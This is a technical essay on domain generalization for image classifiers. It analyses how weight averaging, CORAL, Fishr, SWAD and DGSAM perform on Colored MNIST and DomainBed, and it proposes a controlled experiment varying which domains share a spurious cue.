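### How averaging can strengthen a wrong cue

Suppose a network adds up evidence from two cues, shape and colour. Shape has a weight of 1.0 in every run and always favours the correct class. The weight on colour varies independently between runs, with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.3. Colour also favours the correct class in the source domains, but in the target domain it favours the wrong one, so the correct class scores 1.0 minus the colour weight.

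A single run is right on the target if its colour weight is below 1.0, which happens about 75% of the time. Averaging 20 runs shrinks the standard deviation to 0.07 and raises the probability to 99.9%. If shape has a weight of only 0.6, the same calculation gives 25% for one run and 0.1% for the average. The last column of the table is for runs whose colour weights have a correlation of 0.5.

| Weight on shape | One run | Average of 20 independent runs | Average of 20 correlated runs |
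|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 75% | 99.9% | 82% |
| 0.6 | 25% | 0.1% | 18% |

Averaging strengthens whatever the runs have in common, whether it is right or wrong. Validation on the source domains does not show which it is, because both cues favour the correct class there and nearly every run is right in both rows. In the earlier decomposition of the error, averaging reduces the variance but not the bias.

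*Fuse to Forget* (2023) tested this idea on models trained to rely on misleading shortcuts. Two models shared one shortcut, and each also had one of its own. Averaging their weights tended to remove the separate shortcuts, but the shared one survived with only a small drop in accuracy. Averaging also removed shortcuts more effectively than training a single model on the combined data.

Those two models learned different shortcuts because they trained on different data. On DomainBed, every run trains on the same pooled source domains, so every run will probably learn any cue that works in most of them. The cues that the averaged models have in common therefore depend on which ones the source domains share.

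### Colored MNIST

Ramé and colleagues tested weight averaging on Colored MNIST, where colour agrees with the label in 90%, 80% or 10% of images, depending on the domain. The first three columns use source-domain validation, and the last uses target-domain validation. Fishr's scores come from its original paper.

| Method | 90% target | 80% target | 10% target | 10% target, chosen on target data |
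|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 71.5% | 73.3% | 10.3% | 21.5% |
| Moving average | 68.9% | 71.8% | 10.0% | 10.2% |
| Ensemble of 20 runs | 71.0% | 72.9% | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| Weight average of 20 runs | 69.1% | 72.6% | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| Greedy weight average | 71.3% | 72.9% | 10.0% | 21.5% |
| Fishr | 72.3% | 73.5% | 10.1% | 58.9% |

With target-domain validation, ERM scores 21.5% on the reversed domain, about twice the score of the moving average. Part of this difference comes from selection, because ERM's score is from the best of 20 runs, and at least one of them evidently relied a little less on colour. The uniform weight average used every run, so it could not benefit from this selection. The greedy average has the same score and standard error as ERM, which suggests that it included only the best run.

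The moving average's best score was also chosen from 20 runs, yet it was still about 10%. Averaging along each run apparently removed the occasional departures from the colour rule. Incompatible weights can't explain the failure on the reversed domain, because the ensemble averages predictions rather than weights and still scored 9.9%.

With source-domain validation, every method scores about 10%, and Fishr loses its advantage. Chen and colleagues found the same in newer runs, with 10.1% for ERM, 10.2% for CORAL and 10.6% for Fishr.

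The results on the two easier targets complicate the explanation. When the target is the 80% domain, colour agrees with the label in 90% of images in one source and 10% in the other, so it carries no information overall and ERM learns shape. Averaging should then make the model rely more on shape, but the moving average lost 1.5 points and the average of 20 runs lost 0.7. Both lost more on the 90% target.

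Label noise limits a shape-only model to 75%, so there was little room for improvement. These small networks were also not pretrained, so the moving average probably included poor early weights. The results show that averaging does not correct a reversed cue, but they do not show that it would have helped without the reversal.

### Gains on each target domain

The real DomainBed datasets provide a less controlled test, in which each held-out domain relates differently to the sources. The table uses Ramé and colleagues' own ERM runs as the baseline, and every method starts with a random classifier.

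| Dataset | Target | ERM | Gain from moving average | Gain from averaging 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | art | 87.6% | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| | cartoons | 80.1% | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| | photos | 97.7% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| | sketches | 76.7% | 3.9 | 6.7 |
| VLCS | Caltech101 | 97.9% | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| | LabelMe | 64.2% | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| | SUN09 | 73.5% | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| | VOC2007 | 74.9% | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| OfficeHome | art | 62.9% | 2.1 | 4.4 |
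| | clip art | 54.0% | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| | product pictures | 75.7% | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| | real photos | 77.0% | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| TerraIncognita | location 100 | 56.3% | −3.1 | −4.1 |
| | location 38 | 43.1% | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| | location 43 | 57.1% | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| | location 46 | 36.7% | 3.5 | 1.1 |
| DomainNet | clip art | 62.6% | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| | infographics | 21.6% | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| | paintings | 50.4% | 3.4 | 3.5 |
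| | quick drawings | 13.8% | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| | real photos | 63.6% | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| | sketches | 52.5% | 3.2 | 2.6 |

Both kinds of averaging helped on 20 of the 22 targets. The drop at camera location 100 may be noise, because ERM's score there has a standard error of 2.9 points and both averages beat the published ERM score of 49.8%.

The loss on LabelMe, a collection of photographs, is smaller but more consistent. It grows to about 1.5 points when the runs start from a classifier trained by linear probing, and SWAD also scores one point below the published ERM result on LabelMe. Yet an ensemble of the same 20 runs gained 0.7 points, or 0.5 with linear probing. If the runs shared a cue that misleads on LabelMe, the ensemble should have lost accuracy too. The loss more likely comes from averaging the weights than from what the source domains have in common.

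The DomainNet results fit dependence on domain structure better. The moving average removed between 5% and 7% of ERM's errors on clip art, paintings, real photos and sketches, but only about 2% on quick drawings and 1% on infographics. ERM is also least accurate on those last two domains. If the source domains contain little that helps with infographics, most runs will make similar mistakes, which averaging cannot cancel. However, infographics and quick drawings may just be harder to recognise, so the pattern alone does not establish the cause.

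Methods that use domain labels also have uneven gains. The Fishr paper by Ramé and colleagues lists accuracy by camera location on TerraIncognita. Compared with the published ERM results, Fishr gained 0.4 points at location 100, 1.8 at location 38 and 4.1 at location 46, and lost 1.2 at location 43. CORAL also gained 4.1 points at location 46, and SWAD gained 4.2. ERM's standard error there is 3.9 points, so an unusually low baseline is a simpler explanation for these similar gains than three such different methods learning the same information about that camera.

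#### Adding labelled target pictures

Another experiment by Ramé and colleagues gives a better idea of what the averaged network learns from the source domains. They trained on three OfficeHome domains, then retrained only the last layer on labelled art pictures.

| Training before the last layer was refitted | No art labels | 20% of art pictures labelled | 80% labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | – | 61.2% | 74.4% |
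| One ERM run on the sources | 62.9% | 68.0% | 74.7% |
| Average of 20 runs on the sources | 67.3% | 70.4% | 78.1% |

Refitting the last layer resets how much weight the network gives each feature. If averaging had only improved those weights, refitting should have removed most of its advantage. Refitting with 20% of the labels cut the advantage from 4.4 points to 2.4, but with 80% it was still 3.4. With 80% of the labels, a single ERM run on the sources improved on ImageNet features by only 0.3 points, while the average improved on them by 3.7. The three sources evidently contain information that is useful for art, and averaging extracts more of it than one run does.

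### What domain labels add to averaging

If averaging already extracts much of what the domains share, explicitly comparing the domains may add less. Cha and colleagues tested this by combining SWAD with CORAL, the feature-matching method.

| Dataset | ERM | CORAL | SWAD | CORAL with SWAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.5% | 86.2% | 88.1% | 88.3% |
| VLCS | 77.5% | 78.8% | 79.1% | 78.9% |
| OfficeHome | 66.5% | 68.7% | 70.6% | 71.3% |
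| TerraIncognita | 46.1% | 47.6% | 50.0% | 51.0% |
| DomainNet | 40.9% | 41.5% | 46.5% | 46.8% |
| Average | 63.3% | 64.5% | 66.9% | 67.3% |

CORAL adds 1.2 points to ERM but only 0.4 to SWAD, so about a third of its benefit remains after weight averaging. Most of this remaining gain comes from OfficeHome and TerraIncognita, where the differences exceed the standard errors. The SWAD runs trained for longer on DomainNet, but the gains are similar without that dataset, at 1.4 and 0.4 points.

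Cha and colleagues take the result to suggest that domain information and flatness have separate benefits. But CORAL's penalty might constrain the features usefully whichever groups of images it compares. Their experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it has no version with shuffled domain labels.

Ramé and colleagues averaged models trained with different objectives, and their results on OfficeHome's art domain suggest a third possibility, that domain labels help by making the models more varied. Their version of Mixup blends pictures from different source domains, so it uses domain labels, as CORAL does.

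| Training objectives | One model | Moving average | Average of 20 | Average of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 62.9% | 65.0% | 67.3% | 67.7% |
| Mixup | 63.1% | 66.2% | 67.8% | 68.4% |
| CORAL | 64.4% | 64.4% | 67.7% | 68.2% |
| ERM and Mixup | – | – | 67.9% | 68.9% |
| ERM and CORAL | – | – | 68.1% | 68.7% |
| All three | – | – | 68.4% | 69.1% |

CORAL beats ERM by 1.5 points with a single model, but by 0.4 points after averaging 20 models and 0.5 after averaging 60. With a moving average taken along one run, CORAL does worse than ERM.

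Replacing some of the CORAL models with ERM models, which don't use domain labels, raised accuracy by 0.4 points when 20 models were averaged and by 0.5 points with 60. This favours variety among the models as the explanation for the extra gain, because if domain information were responsible, the best average should have contained only models that used it. The evidence is weak, however, since the standard errors are 0.2 to 0.4 points. A better comparison would average models trained without domain labels but with equally varied objectives. If that average also reached 69%, other sources of variety could provide the same gain as the labels.

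### Flatness within each domain

Domain labels can also change how a method measures flatness. SAM and SWAD use the pooled loss, which can be flat even when the individual domains' losses are not. Suppose that at the trained weight the photograph loss has a curvature of 6 and the cartoon loss has a curvature of −5.6, so it bends downwards. The pooled curvature is their average, 0.2. If both slopes are zero, moving the weight by 0.5 raises the pooled loss by only 0.025, but it raises the photograph loss by 0.75 and lowers the cartoon loss by 0.70. Opposite slopes can also cancel in the pooled loss.

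*DGSAM* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves that lower pooled sharpness does not imply lower average sharpness in the individual domains. The implication can fail even if the weights are at a minimum in every domain. The table shows an example with two weights. Each pair of numbers gives the curvature along the two directions.

| Solution | Photographs | Cartoons | Pooled | Largest pooled curvature | Largest curvature in each domain |
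|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 0 | 0, 10 | 5, 5 | 5 | 10 |
| B | 6, 0 | 6, 0 | 6, 0 | 6 | 6 |

Solution A has lower pooled sharpness than solution B by this measure, although its loss is sharper in both domains. The Hessian trace would rank the solutions correctly here, because the pooled trace is the mean of the domains' traces. Song and colleagues call solutions like A fake flat minima. They plotted the loss around a SAM solution on PACS and found that the pooled loss was flat while the separate domain losses were sharp.

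#### The DGSAM algorithm

DGSAM replaces SAM's single uphill move with a series of moves, one for each source domain. With $S$ sources, an update has five steps:

1. Put the source domains in a random order.
2. Compute the first domain's gradient at the current weights, store it, and move a distance $\rho$ uphill along it.
3. From the new position, do the same for the next domain, and continue until every domain has had a turn.
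4. Compute the first domain's gradient once more, because its stored gradient comes from the weights before any move.
5. Return to the original weights and take a downhill step using all the stored gradients,

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\frac{S}{S+1}\sum_{j=1}^{S+1}g_j .$$

SAM's uphill move follows the pooled gradient, which can mostly reflect one domain. On DomainNet, Song and colleagues found that repeated moves along the pooled gradient raised some domains' losses much more than others', while moving along each domain's gradient in turn raised them more evenly. The sequential method also needs less computation than SAM. With three source domains, it computes four domain gradients per update instead of six. On PACS, an update took 0.17 seconds, compared with 0.22 for SAM and 0.11 for ERM.

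#### Sharpness and accuracy

Song and colleagues measured how much the loss could rise within a small radius of the trained weights on DomainNet, with infographics as the unseen domain.

| Domain | SAM | DGSAM |
|---|---|---|
| Clip art | 1.63 | 1.17 |
| Paintings | 6.22 | 2.78 |
| Quick drawings | 7.86 | 4.74 |
| Real photos | 4.89 | 4.39 |
| Sketches | 3.38 | 1.80 |
| Mean of the sources | 4.79 | 2.98 |
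| Infographics (unseen) | 70.59 | 42.46 |

DGSAM lowered sharpness in every source domain, by 38% on average, and by 40% on the unseen domain, infographics. The flatness argument depends on this kind of transfer from source to target. But DGSAM's solution and the one it was compared with were both about 14 times as sharp on infographics as on the average source, so a solution that is flat in every source can still be very sharp in the target.

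The same measurements include a pooled sharpness of 6.41 for DGSAM, which cannot be on the same scale as the figures for individual domains. Those average 2.98, and the mean loss across domains cannot rise by more than the average of each domain's largest rise. The pooled figure may have been calculated from the sum of the losses instead of their mean.

DGSAM's accuracy on DomainBed is much higher than SAM's and slightly higher than SWAD's. Song and colleagues took the SAM and SWAD scores from earlier papers.

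| Dataset | SAM | DGSAM | SWAD | DGSAM with SWAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.8% | 88.5% | 88.1% | 88.7% |
| VLCS | 79.4% | 81.4% | 79.1% | 80.9% |
| OfficeHome | 69.6% | 70.8% | 70.6% | 71.4% |
| TerraIncognita | 43.3% | 49.9% | 50.0% | 51.1% |
| DomainNet | 44.3% | 45.5% | 46.5% | 47.1% |
| Average | 64.5% | 67.2% | 66.9% | 67.8% |

About half of DGSAM's lead over SAM comes from TerraIncognita, where SAM did worse than ERM. On PACS, DGSAM beat SAM by 3.9 points on cartoons and on sketches and by 3.3 on art, and matched it on photographs. Combining DGSAM with SWAD gave 67.8% accuracy, 0.9 points above SWAD alone, whereas combining SAM with SWAD lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. Reducing sharpness therefore does not always conflict with weight averaging, and the conflict between SAM and SWAD may have come from how SAM changes the weights.

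Song and colleagues also argue that a benchmark should report the spread across target domains, since success on targets similar to the sources can hide failures on others. The standard deviation across targets, averaged over the five datasets, was 10.3 points for DGSAM, 11.2 for SWAD and 11.4 for ERM. A smaller spread is useful only if the weak domains improve, as they did on PACS, because a method could also reduce the spread by doing worse on strong domains such as photographs.

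It is less clear that the domain labels caused DGSAM's gain. Taking several uphill steps is probably not enough, because Lookbehind-SAM does this without separating the domains and scored 64.7%. But SAGM, which pools the domains, reached 66.1%, so using sharpness better can close much of the gap without labels. On LabelMe, where weight averaging lost accuracy, DGSAM scored 67.0% and FAD, another pooled flatness method, scored 66.8%. A direct test would be to run DGSAM on random groups of pictures instead of domains. If accuracy stayed at 67.2%, the gain would come from the series of smaller gradients rather than the domain structure.

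### Methods that use relations between domains

CORAL, Fishr and DGSAM treat all source domains alike. They use labels to tell domains apart but do not represent how the domains are related, for example that paintings are closer to photographs than to sketches. Other methods try to represent such relations.

*Improving Domain Generalization with Domain Relations* (2023) gives each pair of domains a similarity score. For satellite images in which each country is a domain, the score can come from geographical proximity. Since neighbouring countries may use their land differently, the method also learns a similarity from the domains' metadata and takes a weighted sum of the two. The method requires metadata that describe how the domains are related, which a dataset like PACS does not provide.

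*AdapterSoup* (2023) uses the relations between domains to choose which weights to average. It trains adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a pretrained language model, on separate text domains. For a new domain, it selects up to five adapters and averages their weights. One selection method compares the numerical representations of 100 sentences from each domain. Another groups text into clusters and favours the training domains whose clusters contain the most text from the new domain. Using ten adapters instead of five did not significantly improve the results.

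Choosing the adapters requires text from the new domain, but not labels, so the method does not solve the usual DomainBed problem, in which the target is unavailable until testing. It does address the danger in the shape and colour example, because it can leave out a model whose cues are wrong for the target, whereas a uniform soup includes every model.

#### Relations shared by only some domains

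*Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* argues that looking for what all domains share can remove useful information. Each additional domain adds a condition on the features. If the features satisfy every condition exactly, the information they contain about the label cannot increase as domains are added.

The paper illustrates the problem with four domains and two features. The first feature equals the label in domains 1 and 2 and is random noise in domains 3 and 4, while the second feature does the reverse. Neither feature behaves the same way in every domain, so a method that requires features to do so has to suppress at least one of them. A pooled classifier that weights both equally and breaks ties at random is right 75% of the time, and averaging many such classifiers doesn't change that. A model that could identify which pair of domains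 a picture came from would be right every time.

MESSI, the paper's method, is designed to learn these groups. It sends each picture through several small networks, called experts, in varying proportions, and aligns two domains' features for a class only to the extent that both domains use the same expert. The paper's tests of this method on PACS used the same network throughout.

| What the training aligned | PACS accuracy |
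|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.1% |
| All domains and classes | 87.1% |
| Random subsets | 87.0% |
| Learned subsets | 89.0% |
| Learned subsets, with penalties for indecisive or unbalanced routing | 90.9% |

Aligning all domains lowered performance by 2.0 points, which supports the argument against requiring the same features in every domain. The advantage of learned subsets is harder to interpret, because they did no better than no alignment when the routing penalties were removed, and the random subsets were a weak control that overlapped by 95% with the alignment of all domains.

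The same paper increased the number of source domains from 3 to 17 on a version of Colored MNIST with rotated digits, keeping the total number of training images fixed. The target had upright digits and colours unrelated to the label. With a weak penalty, CORAL's accuracy peaked at 72.0% and fell to 69.4% with 17 sources. With a penalty 500 times as strong, it fell from 67.7% to 59.8%. MESSI fell from 75.3% to 73.5%.

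These results show that strict alignment becomes more harmful as the sources become more varied. The comparison includes only CORAL and MESSI, so it does not show how weight averaging depends on domain structure. Adding a source also changes several things at once, including the range of rotations, the strength of the colour cue and the number of images per domain.

### An experiment that varies only the domain structure

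No published experiment appears to measure the gain from weight averaging while changing only which domains share a cue. No one appears to have published results for Fishr combined with weight averaging either. One experiment could cover both gaps.

The experiment could use ordinary photographs and a pretrained network, since averaging did not help on Colored MNIST even when colour was harmless. Each photograph would get a coloured border, and the rate at which border colour agrees with the label would be set separately for each domain. The photographs would otherwise be alike in all domains, so the network could not recognise a domain from its style. The table gives possible agreement rates for a task with two classes and three source domains of equal size.

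| Condition | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | All sources | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even sources, same cue | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Even sources, reversed cue | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Uneven sources, same cue | 95% | 95% | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Uneven sources, reversed cue | 95% | 95% | 50% | 80% | 20% |

The pooled training data have the same statistics in all four conditions, so ERM, SAM and weight averaging should learn the same things from even and uneven sources. If averaging helps when the cue stays the same but hurts when it reverses, its gain depends on what the target shares with the sources. Fishr should differ from ERM mainly when the sources are uneven, because the border's reliability varies between domains only in that case. Shuffling the domain labels would bring each group back to about 80% agreement, so any benefit that remained after shuffling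 could not come from domain information.

Combining Fishr with averaging could help more than either alone. In the shape and colour example with a shape weight of 0.6, suppose Fishr's penalty lowers the mean colour weight from 0.8 to 0.4 and leaves its standard deviation at 0.3. The chance of being right would then rise from about 25% to 75% for a single run, and from 0.1% to 99.9% for an average of 20 runs. If the penalty lowered the mean colour weight only to 0.7, the average would still be wrong almost every time.

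Each method would need several independent groups of runs. Its settings would have to be fixed in advance or chosen on source data, so that information about the target domain could not influence the result.
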